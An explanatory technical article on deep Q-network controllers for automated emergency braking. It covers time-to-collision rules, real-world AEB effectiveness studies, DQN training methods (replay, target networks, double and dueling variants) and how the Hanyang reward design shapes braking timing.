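# Deep Q-network controllers for automated emergency braking: how they are built, tested in simulation and judged

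## What does automated emergency braking do, and why train it by reinforcement learning?

Automated emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes automatically when a collision is imminent, which can prevent the crash or only reduce its speed. Early systems reacted to vehicles ahead, and many current ones also brake for pedestrians and cyclists. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026), from the American insurers' road-safety institute, reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a 2016 pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the United States.

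In most conventional systems, engineers write the rule that determines when to brake. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), at Hanyang University in Seoul, tried to have the controller learn the timing instead. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward expected from each of a few fixed braking actions. Ten times a second, the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Groups in Turin, Lund, Istanbul and Salento have since trained controllers of the same family and tested them almost entirely in simulated traffic.

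### From sensor to brake

An AEB system works in a sequence of steps, all of which appear in MathWorks' *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a worked example for engineers who use the company's simulation software. A radar and a camera each detect objects ahead. A fusion and tracking step combines their detections and gives the position and velocity of each object relative to the ego vehicle, the one that the controller drives. Requiring several sensors to contribute helps to keep out phantom objects. The next step picks the most important object, usually the lead vehicle (the one directly ahead in the same lane) or a pedestrian in the car's path. From that object's distance and speed, the system estimates the risk and decides whether to brake and how hard. A controller then releases the accelerator and commands the deceleration, and the brakes take a moment to build up force.

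The DQN studies replace the decision step and mostly assume that the earlier steps work. In the Hanyang study, the simulator gave the agent the pedestrian's relative position with slight noise added. If a camera missed a real pedestrian, neither a learned controller nor a written rule could respond to them.

### The rule it would replace

The usual measure of risk is time-to-collision (TTC), the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed:

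$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two vehicles, and the formula makes sense only while the ego vehicle is the faster of the two. Time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, measures how exposed the follower is to a sudden stop, whereas TTC shows whether a crash is already developing. A car following 20 m behind another at 50 km/h has a headway of 1.4 s, and if both hold that speed they will not collide. If the lead vehicle slows to 40 km/h, TTC becomes 7.2 s while the headway is still 1.4 s.

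The conventional rule compares TTC with a series of thresholds. As TTC falls, the system first warns the driver, then brakes partly, then fully. Andersson's *Model-Based Approach to Resource-Efficient Object Fusion for an Autonomous Braking System* describes a truck version that Scania put on the road in September 2013. It warns the driver, applies a rather harsh warning brake if the driver does nothing, and then makes a full emergency brake.

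Some designers fix the thresholds in seconds. Xie, Wu and colleagues used a single threshold of 1.0 s in *V2V Communication-based AEB Validation in Traffic Accident Simulation Scenario*, reasoning that surprised drivers take 1.0 to 1.3 s on average to brake and so cannot respond in time below it. MathWorks varies the thresholds with speed. Its full-braking threshold is the time the car needs to stop, $v_{\text{ego}}/a_{\text{brake}}$. The partial-braking thresholds have the same form but are longer, because gentler braking takes longer to stop a car, so partial braking starts first. The warning threshold also includes the driver's reaction time. In a MathWorks simulation where a child steps out from behind other vehicles, the sensors detect the child at 2.3 s and the warning follows at once. Partial braking starts at 2.4 s, and the car stops at 4.1 s with about 2.1 m to spare.

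A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle needs about 16 m to stop, assuming that 0.3 s passes before the brakes act and that the car then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It covers 4.2 m during the delay and $13.9^2/(2 \times 8) = 12.1$ m while braking. At 13.9 m/s, 16 m corresponds to a TTC of about 1.2 s. With a fixed threshold of 1.0 s, the car would brake too late and hit the obstacle at about 22 km/h. With the speed-dependent threshold, which is 1.7 s at this speed, it would stop about 8 m short. At 100 km/h the stopping distance is 57 m and the corresponding TTC is 2.0 s, which is why thresholds should rise with speed.

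The 0.3 s covers only the lag after the decision to brake. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, measured the full delay on a test track, using ten production cars built between 2019 and 2022 and a pedestrian dummy that walked out from behind a fence. The cars took a median of 1.17 s to reach full braking from the moment half the dummy was visible, and the middle 80% of runs fell between 0.88 and 1.50 s. Replacing 0.3 s with 1.17 s, and allowing for the roughly 3 km/h the cars lost in that time, increases the stopping distance from 50 km/h to about 27 m and the TTC to 1.9 s. Some of the measured time may be deliberate, since a system can wait until full braking is necessary. Still, a simulated controller with perfect positions and a 0.3 s lag has a much easier job than these cars had. The car did not brake at all in 12 of the 207 valid runs. All 12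 involved the same two cars, and Taylor could not rule out a fault in those vehicles, such as poor camera calibration.

### Two ways to be wrong

A braking system can act too late, causing a crash that earlier braking would have avoided or made less severe. It can also brake when there is no real danger, which is called false braking. False braking can cause a rear-end collision with the following car, and it makes drivers trust the system less.

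One simulated run by Xie and colleagues included both a seemingly unnecessary activation and one that came too late to prevent a crash. They rebuilt a real accident in which a long, turning truck hid a second truck that had swerved into the path of an oncoming car. Their rule triggered braking when the time to collision was under 1.0 s and the sideways distance was under 2 m. The car first braked for the turning truck, whose tail came within 1.9 m but never touched it. A quarter of a second later it braked again for the second truck, but it could lose only 4.5 of its 65 km/h before the impact. Narrowing the 2 m limit would have removed the first activation and delayed the second.

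Pedestrians make the conflict sharper because their behaviour can change in a single step. In Taylor's tests the dummy came into view about 2 to 2.5 m from the middle of the car's path, walking at 5 km/h, so it was in front of the car 1.4 to 1.8 s later. If a person is standing at that spot on the pavement, a system that waits for the first step has at most 1.8 s to stop the car. The median car needs roughly that long to stop from 50 km/h, and slower-stopping cars need longer. Braking before the first step would mean braking for everyone who stands near the kerb, and nearly all of them will stay there.

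With the same information, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better information, from a second sensor or an earlier sign that somebody is about to walk, can reduce both. A better decision rule can also help, but only by using information in the inputs that the old rule ignored.

### Learning to brake by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) describe the process in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control*. At each time step, the agent observes a *state* and chooses an *action*. Its surroundings then change, and it receives a number called the *reward*. Training aims to find a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent is not told the right actions,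 so it learns which ones bring reward by trying them.

In the Hanyang study, the state is the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps. The controller can choose not to brake, or to decelerate at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The reward includes a penalty for braking while the pedestrian is still far away, to discourage early braking, and a large penalty for a collision, which increases with speed, to discourage late braking. A procedure called Q-learning uses these penalties to improve its estimates of the long-term reward of each action. Each simulated encounter, or *episode*, starts when the sensors detect a pedestrian. It ends when the car stops, the car passes the pedestrian safely, the pedestrian reaches the far side, or the car comes within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian, which counts as a crash. The car's starting speed varies at random between 10 and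 60 km/h, and the pedestrian crosses in half of the episodes and stays put in the rest.

A reinforcement learning agent learns by making mistakes, and in emergency braking those mistakes include running people over. It also needs a great deal of practice, which Kuutti and colleagues name as the method's main drawback because it requires long simulations or expensive driving. The Hanyang agent's results settled only after about 2,000 episodes. Crashes are the most instructive episodes, and researchers can produce hundreds of them only in a simulator.

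### Why learn, and why not

Chae and colleagues argue that conventional systems prescribe a braking protocol for each situation, and that no set of protocols can anticipate everything that happens on real roads. A pedestrian's position, speed, direction and moment of crossing are all uncertain, and measurement error and road conditions add to the uncertainty. Kuutti and colleagues add that engineers spend a long time tuning rule-based controllers by hand, and that the tuned controllers generalise poorly to new scenarios. With reinforcement learning, the developer describes the desired behaviour and the controller learns its settings through training.

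The part about protocols is overstated for emergency braking, because a TTC comparison applies the same formula to a parked lorry, a slow car and a child in the road. The argument for learning is stronger when a person is standing at the kerb, since the formula doesn't predict what they will do next. By trying many encounters, an agent can discover a sensible hedge, such as braking lightly at first and hard once the person steps out. The Hanyang agent did brake in that order, though the staged rule does so too. The hedge also depends on how often pedestrians step out in the simulator. An agent trained where every second pedestrian walks into the road learns the right amount of caution for that simulator, but pedestrians step out much less often at real kerbs. Learning doesn't remove the need for tuning either. The designers had to choose four weights in the Hanyang reward, and they warn that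 a poor balance makes the agent either too conservative or reckless.

Engineers who prefer rules can argue that rules can be inspected. The staged system has a handful of thresholds, and after an unwanted stop somebody can look up which one the TTC crossed and why. The Hanyang network is small by current standards, but it has about 23,000 adjustable numbers, and none of them means anything by itself. These engineers can also argue that rules are already in production and have a track record.

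### What production systems prevent

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator pool their data. Its 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to 21.2 million police-reported crashes. Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

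Nobody knows exactly how far each car had driven, so the analysts use a crash type that AEB should not affect, such as being struck from behind, as a stand-in for exposure. If $S$ counts striking crashes and $C$ these control crashes, the estimated effect is

$$1 - \frac{S_{\text{with}}/C_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{without}}/C_{\text{without}}}$$

before adjustment for things like driver age, weather and speed limit. If cars without AEB strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it strike 51, the reduction is 49%. A separate check makes the method more believable: NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the regulator's summary of the programme, reports a 50% reduction from analysis that uses each vehicle's actual mileage, against 48% from the crash-based method.

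Vehicles with AEB also have fewer injury crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports reductions of 55.3% in rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% in those with serious or fatal injuries, where high speeds and impaired drivers may make AEB less effective. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and other people outside vehicles were only 8.5% lower (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, worked with General Motors to study about 12 million of its vehicles from model years 2020–2024 and found 57% fewer rear-end injury crashes and 35% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. The rear-end results are similar in both studies, but the pedestrian results differ widely. The newer, single-maker fleet may explain part of the gap, although PARTS found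 no statistically significant improvement in pedestrian braking between older and newer models.

Every AEB car in the PARTS data also had a forward collision warning, so some of the 49% reduction came from drivers braking when they heard the warning. The records do not show whether AEB was switched on, so the estimates are probably lower than the effect of a working system.

AEB's record is weaker in some conditions. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB make up more than their usual share of rear-end striking crashes on curves, on wintry surfaces and among older drivers, though this association does not establish why. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026), NHTSA cites trouble at high speed and in low light as grounds for delaying a stricter federal standard from 2029 to 2031,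 and asks the industry for data on false braking.

A learned decision step would help with only some of these problems. Darkness largely affects the camera and the tracker. Curves are partly a problem for them too, because the system has to work out which vehicle is in its own lane. Ice does affect the braking decision. If grip halves, the car in the earlier calculation needs 28 m to stop instead of 16 m, so it should brake 2.0 s before impact instead of 1.2 s. A controller that could estimate grip could start braking sooner, but the Hanyang agent's inputs, its own speed and the pedestrian's position, include no direct measure of grip.

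## How does a deep Q-network learn when to brake?

The Hanyang controller takes 15 inputs: the car's speed and the pedestrian's position along and across the road, from each of five past readings. These pass through five hidden layers of 100, 70, 50, 70 and 100 units. The four outputs are scores, one for each braking level (0, 2.9, 5.9 and 9.8 m/s²). The car starts to brake at the first time step when one of the three braking scores exceeds the score for not braking. The controller has no separate rule about timing, so it learns when to brake by learning accurate scores.

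The inputs go back five steps because a single position does not show whether the pedestrian is moving. In Chae and colleagues' simulations, pedestrians crossed at 2 to 4 m/s, so they moved 0.8 to 1.6 m in the 0.4 s between the oldest and newest readings. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) faced the same problem in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the deep Q-network, a network that learned to play seven video games from screen images. They gave it the last four frames instead of one. Like the Hanyang network, it had one output per action, so a single pass scored every option.

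### What the scores mean

Each score is an estimate of a *Q-value*, the expected future reward from one action. If the agent chooses braking level $a$ in situation $s$ and follows a policy $\pi$ from then on, the Q-value is

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2\, r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards for this step and the ones after it. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward a little more for every step that the agent has to wait for it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over everything the agent cannot know, such as whether the pedestrian will step out. Given the Q-values, the agent follows the *greedy* policy, which simply takes the action with the highest one:

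$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a q_\pi(s,a)$$

The Hanyang rewards are all zero or negative, so the Q-values never rise above zero, and the best action is the one with the smallest expected penalty.

### One update in numbers

An agent could estimate a Q-value by playing out the same situation many times and averaging the totals. Q-learning instead learns from each 0.1 s step, without waiting for the episode to finish. It relies on a relation that correct Q-values satisfy under the greedy policy, the *Bellman equation*:

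$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation one step later and $a'$ is any action available there. The value of braking at some level now equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best choice at the next one. While the estimates are still wrong, the two sides disagree. The size of the disagreement is the *temporal-difference error*:

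$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The first two terms together form the *target*, the number towards which training pulls the current estimate $Q(s,a)$.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 20 m from a crossing pedestrian and brakes at 5.9 m/s² for one step. The Hanyang reward for that step is about −0.3. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Let the current estimate for this choice be −4.0 and the discount factor 0.9, and let the estimates at the next step, from no braking to full braking, be −3.6, −3.2, −2.0 and −3.4. The best of these is −2.0, so

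$$\text{target} = -0.3 + 0.9 \times (-2.0) = -2.1, \qquad \delta = -2.1 - (-4.0) = 1.9$$

The prospects look better than the agent estimated, so the estimate should rise. The original form of Q-learning stores its estimates in a table and moves the entry by a fraction of the error. With a fraction of 0.1, the new entry is $-4.0 + 0.1 \times 1.9 = -3.81$.

A deep Q-network uses a neural network instead of a table because speeds and distances vary continuously, so a braking agent would almost never meet the same situation twice. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces $\delta^2$, which also changes the estimates for similar situations. This lets the agent respond sensibly at distances it never met exactly in training, but correcting one estimate can make another worse.

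When an episode ends there is no next step, so the target is the final reward alone, which is roughly −100 for a crash in the Hanyang study. At first, only the step just before the impact gets this value. When the agent next trains on the step before that, the target is about $0.9 \times (-100) = -90$, and one step further back it is about −81. The penalty spreads backwards in this way until it reaches a moment when braking could still have prevented the crash. There the maximum in the formula picks the braking action, which has a much higher value, so the penalty spreads no further back. The agent therefore finds the last moment to brake without anybody working out a stopping distance for it.

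### How far ahead the agent looks

The discount factor determines how much a distant crash matters now. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later has weight $\gamma^k$. With 0.1 s steps, the weights fall as follows:

| Time until the crash | Steps | Weight with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Weight with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 1 s | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 2 s | 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 3 s | 30 | 4% | 74% |

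With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash penalty of 100 that is 3 s ahead counts for only about 4 points, against 74 points with 0.99. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 9.8 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop, plus the 3 m gap to the pedestrian required in the Hanyang study. It must start braking about 0.9 s before it would reach the pedestrian, when the penalty has about 39% of its weight. Braking at 2.9 m/s² takes about 33 m plus the same gap, so the car must start 2.6 s before, when the weight is 6.5%. An agent with the lower discount factor can therefore learn to brake hard at the last moment but has little reason to brake gently earlier.

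When all the rewards are penalties, discounting also favours delaying them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a braking penalty postponed by one second counts only 35% as much as an immediate one. This encourages the agent to brake late, even if the designer didn't intend it.

Published studies use different discount factors. Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues (2026), in *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. They chose 0.9 so that the agent would consider long-term safety, and they credit the value to the Hanyang study by Chae and colleagues, which does not state its discount factor. Khlifi, Othmani and Kherallah (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Autonomous Driving*, used 0.99 for an agent that drives whole routes. How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of a step. With a discount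 factor of 0.9, it would look half as many seconds ahead with steps of 0.05 s as with steps of 0.1 s.

### Acting at random

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would never find out that a neglected one is better. The usual solution is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-scoring one otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play and kept it there for the rest of training. Khlifi and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.0001 over 2,000 episodes. By their formula, one action in ten is random after 500 episodes and one in a hundred after 1,000.

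The agent can learn the value of driving well even while driving partly at random, because the target uses the best next action and not the one the agent actually takes. The random actions are used only in training, since nobody would want a finished controller to brake at random.

In braking, however, choosing actions purely at random produces few useful experiences. A Hanyang agent that picks among its four braking levels at random decelerates at 4.65 m/s² on average. From 50 km/h it would stop after about 21 m, while the pedestrian is 69 m ahead at the start of the episode. From 60 km/h it would stop after 30 m, with the pedestrian 83 m ahead. The agent would almost never reach the pedestrian, so it has to learn not to brake unnecessarily before it can encounter situations where it needs to brake. Chae and colleagues found that crashes were rare in training and added a separate memory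 for them.

Hafidi and colleagues gave their agent six commands, only one of which accelerates the car, so an agent choosing at random takes a long time to learn to move. For the first 50 episodes, they therefore made it accelerate 80% of the time. This caused early crashes that the agent could learn from.

### The replay memory and the frozen copy

Training a neural network on each step as it happens works badly, because two steps 0.1 s apart are almost the same example. The agent instead stores each experience in a *replay memory*, as a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and draws a random batch from it at each update. In the Hanyang controller, each batch contains 32 experiences and the memory holds 10,000. At 0.1 s per step, the full memory covers about 17 minutes of driving, or some 200 encounters if each lasts five seconds.

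Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for replay:

- It lets the agent use an experience more than once. An agent with the Hanyang settings that makes one update per step would use each experience about 32 times before it drops out of the memory.
- Random draws mix different encounters in one batch, so the examples are less alike.
- It dampens a feedback loop between what the agent prefers and what it sees. A braking agent that currently favours early, hard stops will gather only experiences of early, hard stops. With a memory, it also trains on what happened when it behaved otherwise.

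Uniform sampling seldom selects rare events, even when they are important. If the Hanyang memory held a single crash among its 10,000 experiences, the crash would appear in about one batch in 310. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a method that more often samples experiences with large temporal-difference errors, from which the agent presumably has the most to learn. A deep Q-network using this method outperformed one using uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

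The other addition is the *target network*, a frozen copy of the network. In the worked update, the estimate for the current situation rises from −4.0. The next situation differs from it by about 1.4 m of road, so the same change in the weights is likely to raise the next estimates too. This would raise the target, which would raise the current estimate again, and the network would be chasing its own output. To prevent this, the agent computes the target from the copy:

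$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the *online network*, which learns at every update, and $\theta^-$ for those of the frozen copy. The agent periodically overwrites $\theta^-$ with $\theta$. Between copies the target does not change, so training resembles ordinary fitting to fixed answers. Khlifi and colleagues copy the weights every four episodes. Chae and colleagues also copy them periodically but do not report the interval, the exploration schedule or the discount factor, so anyone who repeats their experiment has to guess all three.

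### Why the estimates come out too high

The maximum in the target makes it systematically too high, because the estimates are never exact and taking the maximum tends to select one that is too high. In the worked update, suppose that all four braking levels were really worth −3.0 at the next step. This is roughly plausible, since braking at any level for 0.1 s changes the car's speed by less than 1 m/s and the agent can make up for a poor choice at the following step. The correct target would be $-0.3 + 0.9 \times (-3.0) = -3.0$. The agent used −2.1 because its estimate for 5.9 m/s² was a full point too high.

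van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a formula for the average size of this effect. If $m$ actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error, spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, the target is too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With four braking levels, each target is too high by about $0.6\,\gamma\epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimates. If errors reach one point and $\gamma = 0.9$, the excess is about 0.54 points. The next update builds on the inflated value, so the excess accumulates. If a new excess entered at each of 50 steps, the total would be about 5 points with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 23 points with $\gamma = 0.99$. That is an extreme case, since the four levels are not always equally good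 and errors shrink with training, but it shows that a higher discount factor lets the error build up over more steps.

Overestimating the value of every action by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking of the actions stays the same, but uneven errors can change it. If a braking agent receives only penalties, overestimation means that it expects smaller penalties than it will receive. The car can brake late if the agent overestimates the value of not braking more than that of braking, or unnecessarily if the reverse is true.

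*Double Q-learning* separates the two jobs of the maximum, choosing an action and judging its worth. In the version by van Hasselt and colleagues, double DQN, the online network chooses and the frozen copy judges:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

We can now repeat the example update with both sets of estimates for the next step. The earlier figures came from the frozen copy.

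| Braking level at the next step | True value | Online network | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −3.1 | −3.6 |
| 2.9 m/s² | −3.0 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| 5.9 m/s² | −3.0 | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| 9.8 m/s² | −3.0 | −2.8 | −3.4 |

The online network gives its highest value to braking at 9.8 m/s². The frozen copy gives that action a value of −3.4, so the target is $-0.3 + 0.9 \times (-3.4) = -3.36$, and the temporal-difference error falls from 1.9 to 0.64. The new target is 0.36 too low, whereas the old one was 0.9 too high. Over many updates, some targets are too high and others too low, and these errors roughly cancel if the two networks' mistakes are unrelated.

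Double DQN's two networks can overrate the same action because one is an older copy of the other. If the online network had also overrated 5.9 m/s², double DQN would have arrived at the same −2.1 as before. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, attribute the overestimation that persists in double DQN to this link between the networks. They trained two sets of estimates on different batches and used each set to evaluate the actions chosen by the other. Across 57 Atari games, their method reduced overestimation further and beat double DQN on 47 of them, but ran 11% slower.

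van Hasselt and colleagues had measured the problem directly. They compared the values that each agent predicted with the discounted rewards that it went on to collect. On the six Atari games that they show in detail, DQN's predictions were consistently too high, in two cases enormously so, and its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the truth and its training was more stable.

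The evidence from driving is weaker. Khlifi and colleagues trained DQN and double DQN in the CARLA driving simulator, on routes through a simulated town, with camera images as input and six combinations of steering and speed as actions. Over 2,000 episodes, the DQN agent's reward fluctuated without a clear trend, while the double DQN agent's reward rose. They conclude that double DQN significantly reduces overestimation. But they never compare predicted values with the rewards that followed, so the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't test it. They also show only one reward curve for each method, so the difference could be due to chance. The task was to drive a whole route, so the result provides little evidence about how a DQN learns when to brake.

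Hafidi and colleagues, whose agent does brake, found no advantage for double DQN over plain DQN. The average reward of both levelled off at around 200 over the first 500 training episodes. Braking researchers could easily settle the matter with the check that van Hasselt and colleagues used, since a simulator records every reward.

### Separating the danger from the choice

In many situations the braking level hardly matters, because the road is clear or the pedestrian is far away. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a network for such cases. Its last layers split into two branches. One estimates the *state value* $V(s)$, roughly how good the situation is whatever the agent does next. The other estimates the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, how much better or worse each action is than the others. The network then combines them:

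$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\right)$$

Suppose that $V$ is −20 and that the advantages, from no braking to full braking, are −9, −3, 4 and 8. Their average is zero, so adding them to $V$ gives Q-values of −29, −23, −16 and −12. The car brakes fully because that action has the highest Q-value. Without subtracting the average, the network could add 10 to $V$ and take 10 from every advantage without changing the Q-values, so the two branches would not reliably estimate the state's value and the actions' advantages.

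This lets the agent learn about danger from every experience. If it approaches a pedestrian without braking, the update to $V$ also changes the estimates for the three braking levels it did not try. In a plain network, the update directly corrects only the output for the chosen action, and the other outputs change only through shared layers.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues looked at what each branch responded to in a driving game. The value branch responded to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage branch responded little to the picture until a car was immediately ahead.

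It is uncertain how much a braking agent gains from the dueling design. In a maze-like test where the correct values were known, the dueling network learned no faster than a plain one with five actions, and learned faster only with ten and twenty. The Hanyang agent has four actions, so it may gain little. But Hafidi and colleagues, whose agent has six, saw the average reward reach about 700 with the dueling design alone and about 1,500 when they combined it with double DQN. They expected the design to help where small differences in brake pressure matter a great deal. Wang, Schaul and colleagues give nearly the opposite reason, that it helps where the actions are about equally good. This is true most of the time when following a car at a steady distance. Hafidi and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between repeated runs, so the size of the gain is less certain than the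 curves suggest.

### What four brake levels cost and buy

A network with one output per action can choose only from a fixed list of actions. An agent that needs to brake at 4.4 m/s² to stop in the right place must switch between 2.9 and 5.9 m/s², spending about half the time at each. A car at 50 km/h also travels 1.4 m between decisions, so it may start braking up to that much later than it should.

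Every switch is a jolt. The usual measure is *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration changes. Going from no braking to 2.9 m/s² in one 0.1 s step is a commanded jerk of 29 m/s³, and going straight to full braking is 98 m/s³. Real brakes build up force gradually, so passengers feel less than this. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, a Lund University study of emergency braking in a line of three vehicles, include the squared jerk of the braking command among the costs to minimise:

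$$\left(\frac{u_n - u_{n-1}}{\Delta t}\right)^2$$

Here $u_n$ is the commanded acceleration at step $n$ and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. By this measure, a single jump to 9.8 m/s² scores 9,604, while ten equal steps to the same level total 960. The Hanyang agent can't brake in ten steps because its list has only two levels between no braking and full braking. Going through both would still score about 3,260. A jolt hardly matters in a real emergency, but it does matter when the agent brakes lightly as a precaution, which a cautious controller may do often.

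More braking levels would make braking smoother. Chae and colleagues note that their method allows more levels, or continuous braking, but did not try either. The agent has to practise each added level, and the maximum is taken over more errors. In the formula above, the overestimate grows from $0.6\,\gamma\epsilon$ with four levels to about $0.9\,\gamma\epsilon$ with twenty. With a continuous range of forces, the agent cannot compare a separate output for each force, so continuous-action methods commonly train a second network to propose the force.

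A short list of commands makes the agent easier to train and to check. Picking the highest of four scores takes no optimisation, and the agent gets plenty of practice with each command. Hafidi and colleagues chose fixed levels partly because the commands are easy to interpret. They used full braking, 70%, 40% and 20% brake pressure, coasting, and full acceleration. An engineer reviewing a run can see which command the car received at each step. The scores also show how close the decision was. For example, if the scores for not braking and for light braking were −3.0 and −3.1, a slightly different input might have reversed the choice.

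## How does the reward shape the braking the agent learns?

A deep Q-network estimates future reward, so the design of the reward indirectly determines when the car brakes. If the agent is penalized only for hitting someone, it can stop for every person on the pavement without penalty and has no reason to drive on. A penalty for braking gives it a reason, but if that penalty is too large, the agent brakes too late. Chae and colleagues describe the two aims as avoiding a collision whatever happens and getting out of the risky situation quickly. Depending on how the reward balances these aims, the results range from late braking to the early, hard braking of the Istanbul agent.

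### What the Hanyang agent pays for

After each step of 0.1 s, the Hanyang agent receives

$$r = -(\alpha x^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v \;-\; (\eta v^2 + \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}]$$

Here $x$ is the distance along the road to the pedestrian in metres, $\Delta v$ is the speed lost during the step and $v$ is the car's speed, both in m/s. $\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}]$ is 1 if the car has come within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The weights are $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 100$. Chae and colleagues call $\Delta v$ "decel" but define it as a change in speed. Reading it as a deceleration in m/s² makes every braking penalty ten times too large.

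The first part of the formula penalizes braking more when the car is farther from the pedestrian. Full braking slows the car by 0.98 m/s in one step. At 50 m, the penalty for that step is $(0.001 \times 50^2 + 0.1) \times 0.98 \approx 2.5$ points, 13 times the penalty of about 0.2 points at 10 m.

The braking penalty depends on how much speed the car loses and where, but not on how sharply it brakes. Three steps at 2.9 m/s² incur roughly the same penalty as one step at 9.8 m/s² in the same place. But gentle braking has to start farther from the pedestrian, where the penalty for each metre per second lost is higher. The table shows the total penalty for a stop from 50 km/h that ends 5 m short of the pedestrian, which is about where the Hanyang agent usually stopped.

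| Braking level | Distance at which braking starts | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m/s² | 38 m | 6.3 |
| 5.9 m/s² | 21 m | 3.2 |
| 9.8 m/s² | 15 m | 2.5 |

If a stop is certain to be necessary, braking late and hard loses the fewest points. Passengers would prefer gentle braking, but the formula has no term for comfort. When the agent can't be sure the pedestrian will step out, a single step of light braking at 20 m loses only 0.15 points and gives it a little more time if they do. This may be why, in the run that Chae and colleagues show in detail, the agent began braking lightly about 20 m away and braked hard later.

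To check how much risk a reward tolerates, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends finding the crash probability at which an agent would be indifferent between a safe choice and a gamble, and comparing it with the risk that people accept. Under this reward, the late, hard stop from 50 km/h loses 2.5 points and a crash loses 102. Ignoring discounting, an agent that had to choose immediately between stopping and driving on would drive on if the chance of a crash was below about 2.4%. It would therefore accept hitting one pedestrian to avoid about 40 unnecessary stops, which no human driver would do. The agent seldom faces this choice, because it can usually wait until the pedestrian moves, but the calculation shows how lightly the weights penalize a crash.

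*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* also warns against unsafe reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer believes will help instead of measuring outcomes. The distance term in the Hanyang formula is an example. It makes the penalty for braking 13 times as large at 50 m as at 10 m because the designers wanted the agent to brake later, although braking at 50 m is not 13 times as harmful. The paper advises designers to keep such guidance separate from the true objective and report the agent's score on both.

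### Why impact speed hardly matters

The second part of the formula, the crash penalty, is $0.01 \times 16.7^2 + 100 \approx 102.8$ points at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and about 100.3 at 18 km/h (5 m/s). A car has 11 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed, but the penalty is only 2.5% larger. These figures are calculated from the published weights, and Chae and colleagues do not discuss them.

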